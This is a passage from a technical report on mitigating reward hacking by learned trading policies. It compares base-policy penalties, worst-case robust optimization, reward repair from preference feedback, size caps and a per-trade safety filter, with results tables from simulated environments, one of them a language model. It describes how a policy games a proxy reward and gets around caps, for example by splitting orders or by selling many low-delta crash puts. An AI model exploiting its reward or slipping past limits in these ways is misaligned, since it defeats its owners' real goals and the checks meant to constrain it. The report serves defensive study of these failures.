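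The result is worse if the losses are missing from the record. A 250-day year in which the desk takes A on 125 days has a 37% chance of containing no loss. In such a year the proxy and the true reward are identical, so r is 1 and λ is zero. The policy then takes A every day, which doubles the expected loss. Assuming a lower correlation as a precaution doesn't help, because with this record the formula's penalty is smaller than the proxy gain for every positive r. The developer has to add the missing loss to the simulator or choose a base policy that doesn't take A.

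### Preparing for the worst true reward

A developer who doesn't know the true reward can consider every reward that would fit what is known about it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take all rewards that have correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and look for the policy whose lowest score across them is highest:

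max over π of [min over R of J(π, R)].

The inner problem has an exact solution. Rescale the proxy and the true reward so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Any reward in the set then has the form

R = rP + √(1 − r²) × W,

where W is uncorrelated with P and could be anything else that the owner cares about. Let G be the average of P under the new policy. The first part of R contributes rG. The second part can do the most damage if W is low exactly where the new policy goes more often than the base policy. The ratio of the two policies' visiting frequencies has variance χ², of which the proxy accounts for G². The lowest possible average of W is therefore −√(χ² − G²), and the worst-case score is

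rG − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²).

For the desk that sold ten calls, the policy that always holds six shares has G = 2.24 and χ² = 9. The worst-case improvement is 1.22 standard deviations, or 1.2 in the original units. This equals the actual gain because, with only three possible holdings, the true reward happens to be the worst in the set.

Liu and colleagues compared this method with the base-policy penalty in the same environments. The scores below are in standard deviations under the base policy, which scores zero.

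| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward, base-policy penalty | 16.9 | −1.0 | 6,000 | 8.3 |
| True reward, robust method | 12.7 | 1.3 | 6,300 | 5.4 |
| Worst case, base-policy penalty | −19,600 | −5.3 million | −27.5 | −1.8 |
| Worst case, robust method | −268 | −63 | −1.7 | −0.1 |

The robust method has a far better worst-case score in every test, as expected, because it trains on that score. The enormous negative scores come from states that the base policy almost never visits, where the reward could be terrible without affecting the correlation. This protection reduced the true reward by a quarter in traffic and by about a third in the language-model test.

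In the pandemic simulator, the base-policy penalty did worse than the base policy, contrary to the earlier result. The penalty and the robust method both need a second neural network to estimate the frequency ratios, and Liu and colleagues found that the original schedule stopped training it too early. Training that network for longer raised the penalty's score from −1.0 to 1.2, close to the robust method's 1.3, so better estimation accounted for most of the difference in true reward.

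Choosing r is a more serious difficulty. In traffic, the robust policy beat the base policy at only two of the nine values tried. Liu and colleagues picked one of those two by choosing the value with the best worst-case score, which requires no knowledge of the true reward. They suggest estimating r from a sample of the base policy's behaviour whose true reward somebody can supply. In trading, the sample would have to include crashes. On the desk's record without a loss, χ² and G² are both 1, so the worst-case formula assigns no risk to taking A every day, whatever r is.

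Another version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. In traffic, this lost hardly any true reward compared with the base-policy penalty. It also identifies the features whose reweighting would hurt the policy most. A trading firm could list tail loss, turnover and average exposure as features. But the policy remains vulnerable to features that nobody lists. When the tests used features that were absent from training, the worst-case score fell from 0.20 to −0.12 in traffic and from 0.65 to −0.17 in the pandemic simulator.

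### Repairing the reward

Instead of restraining the policy, a developer can let it exploit the proxy in a simulator, show people the result and correct the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate this process:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record episodes from this policy and from a reference policy.
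3. Ask a person which episode in each pair is better.
4. Train a network g on the answers, and use the original proxy plus g as the new reward.
5. Repeat.

Many corrections g would fit the answers, so the training adds two preferences for choosing among them. If the proxy already ranked a pair of episodes correctly, g should stay near zero for both. If it ranked them wrongly, g should stay near zero for the better episode, so that the correction lowers the reward of the worse one. This suits proxies that reward some behaviour too highly, as most of those in this report do. Both preferences weaken over time in case the proxy's errors are of a different kind.

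Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators and in a small grid world. It beat the reference policy in all four and matched or beat every alternative they tried, including the best of the penalties from *Correlated Proxies*. It still did so when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network, so a firm without a trustworthy base policy might be able to use it. But a program with access to the true reward gave all the answers, and each result averages only three training runs. In the glucose simulator, the repaired reward also failed when a policy trained on it for long enough.

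Trading records would be harder for people to judge. Suppose the learned policy takes position A every day, the reference policy holds cash, and a reviewer compares their profits over 60 days. In 62% of the pairs, A gains on all 60 days, so the reviewer prefers it. The capped proxy also ranks A higher, and the method leaves those records uncorrected.

In a record with one loss, A has made 59 and lost 200. The reviewer prefers cash, but the proxy counts the loss as 10 and prefers A, so the method lowers the reward for A's record. A ranking of episodes gives little information about the size of a loss, and the reviewer's answer shows only that this one was greater than 59. Taking A stays profitable unless the corrected reward counts the loss as at least 124.

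Reviewers could judge a trade better if they saw the positions and a stress test as well as the profits. Their judgment would then depend on the trade's risk and be less affected by luck.

### Caps on size

A cap on positions, borrowing or order size limits the damage without needing a better reward. The theorem on ineffective ES limits assumes that a trader can take any quantity at the quoted price. A cap of 100 claims of type B breaks that assumption and limits the crash loss to 99. François and colleagues similarly capped borrowing to prevent doubling strategies.

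A bad trade is still bad when a cap limits its size. A policy limited to one unit of A still loses money on average, and the borrowing cap probably determined the size of the hedging policies' bet without making it a hedge.

The cap also has to apply to the total a policy trades in a day. Under the flat trading fee, an order began to lose money above 0.8% of daily volume. A limit of 0.35% per order is below that level, but a policy could still trade 3.5% by sending ten such orders in a day.

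If the owner writes the cap in terms of a flawed measure, the cap has the same flaw. A VaR limit allows any number of units of A that lose in the same event. A limit on positions after hedges would have allowed most of UBS's super seniors, and a position limit that applies only at the close allows any position at noon. If a policy may have a net delta of at most 10, it can sell 10,000 crash puts with a delta of 0.001 each. In a crash each delta approaches 1, and the policy then has about the same exposure as an owner of 10,000 shares. A cap on the number of puts, or on the loss in a specified crash, would have prevented this.

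*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, a small experiment from October 2026, shows that explicit constraints can partly mitigate an exploit. A simulated cleaner learned from a proxy reward that it could satisfy by covering dirt up. The unconstrained policy scored 23 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. The constrained policy also scored 23 on the proxy and never covered any dirt, but it did not learn to finish the job and earned a true reward of 2 out of a possible 4.

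### Filtering each trade

A separate program can enforce limits on a learned policy at every step. In *Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025), a neural network trained on expected shortfall proposes a trade, and the program changes it as little as possible to satisfy a list of constraints. These include caps on leverage and trade size, a limit on how fast trading may change, and a band around the target exposure. Another rule blocks trades whose direction conflicts with a set of signals. The program records which constraint changed a trade and by how much, so a risk manager can review the change later.

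For a limit such as leverage, let h be the remaining room under the cap. The filter requires

h(next step) ≥ (1 − κΔt) × h(now),

where Δt is the length of a step and κ sets how quickly the policy may use up its room. Suppose the cap is 5, the current leverage is 4 and κΔt is 0.5. The room is 1, and at least 0.5 must remain after the next trade. If the network proposes a leverage of 4.9, the filter reduces it to 4.5. One step later it would allow 4.75, so the policy can approach the cap but never cross it by trading.

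Price changes can still push the policy over the leverage limit. With capital of 100 and a leverage of 4.5, the policy holds assets worth 450. If those assets fall by 10% to 405, its capital falls to 55 and its leverage rises to 7.4. The formula then requires it to sell about 65 in the next step. If another constraint limits sales to 50 per step, no trade satisfies both, so the filter relaxes some constraints at a heavy penalty and records the event. Zhang's guarantee covers only steps on which the program can satisfy every constraint, and it assumes that unexpected changes stay within a known bound. A crash is likely to violate both conditions.

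Zhang tested the design on simulated S&P 500 and VIX instruments (the VIX measures the volatility implied by S&P 500 options). Compared with the filter alone, the full system improved the worst 1% to 3% of results and left the middle of the distribution about the same. Zhang reports no violations of the hard constraints on steps where the program could satisfy them all, but this follows from how the filter works and is weak evidence that the constraints were the right ones.

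The paper also reports the effects of removing individual components, but only as better or worse, without figures. Training on average profit instead of ES worsened tail losses even with the filter in place. Removing the exposure band's adjustments and the signal rule led to larger drawdowns near expiry. None of these tests removed the whole filter, so they don't measure how much exploitation it prevents.

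The learned part of the system still has the blind spots of ES. It also includes a KL penalty on changes in its actions, but the penalty compares the policy with a running average of its own recent versions rather than with a trusted hedge. This slows the policy's changes, but it could still drift far over many updates.

### Which method covers which loophole

The table compares the methods on four kinds of loophole: rare losses, errors in data or simulators, trading costs that the cost model leaves out, and reporting dates. "Untested" in the last column means the method's own experiments included no trading.

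| Method | Rare losses | Estimation errors | Trading costs | Reporting dates | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty for leaving the base policy | If the base avoids them and the record includes them | Keeps positions close to familiar ones | If the base trades in small sizes | If the base holds steady | Five simulated environments. **Untested in trading** |
| Training against the worst reward | Same conditions | Same, but sensitive to r | Same condition | Same condition | Same five environments. **Untested in trading** |
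| Reward repair | Weak if reviewers see only profits | Weak if reviewers see only simulated results | If reviewers know the real costs | If reviewers see daily positions | Four simulated environments with simulated reviewers. **Untested in trading** |
| Caps on size | Limit each loss, not the number of losses | Limit the size of a mistaken bet | If they cover all orders in a day | If they apply at all times | Simulated hedging with a borrowing cap, without a controlled comparison |
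| Tail-Safe filter | Only through its caps | Not tested separately | Limits the size and speed of trades | Not tested | One simulated options market, with no test against an unfiltered policy |
| Expected-utility limit | If the model includes them | No | No | No | Proofs. No learned policy |
| Manipulation-proof measure | If the record includes them | No | No | No | Proofs and calculations. No learned policy |
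| Training without drift | No | Removes bets on an estimated drift | No | No | Learned policies in simulated hedging |
| Averaging exposure over every day | No | No | No | Yes | Theory and bank data. No learned policy |
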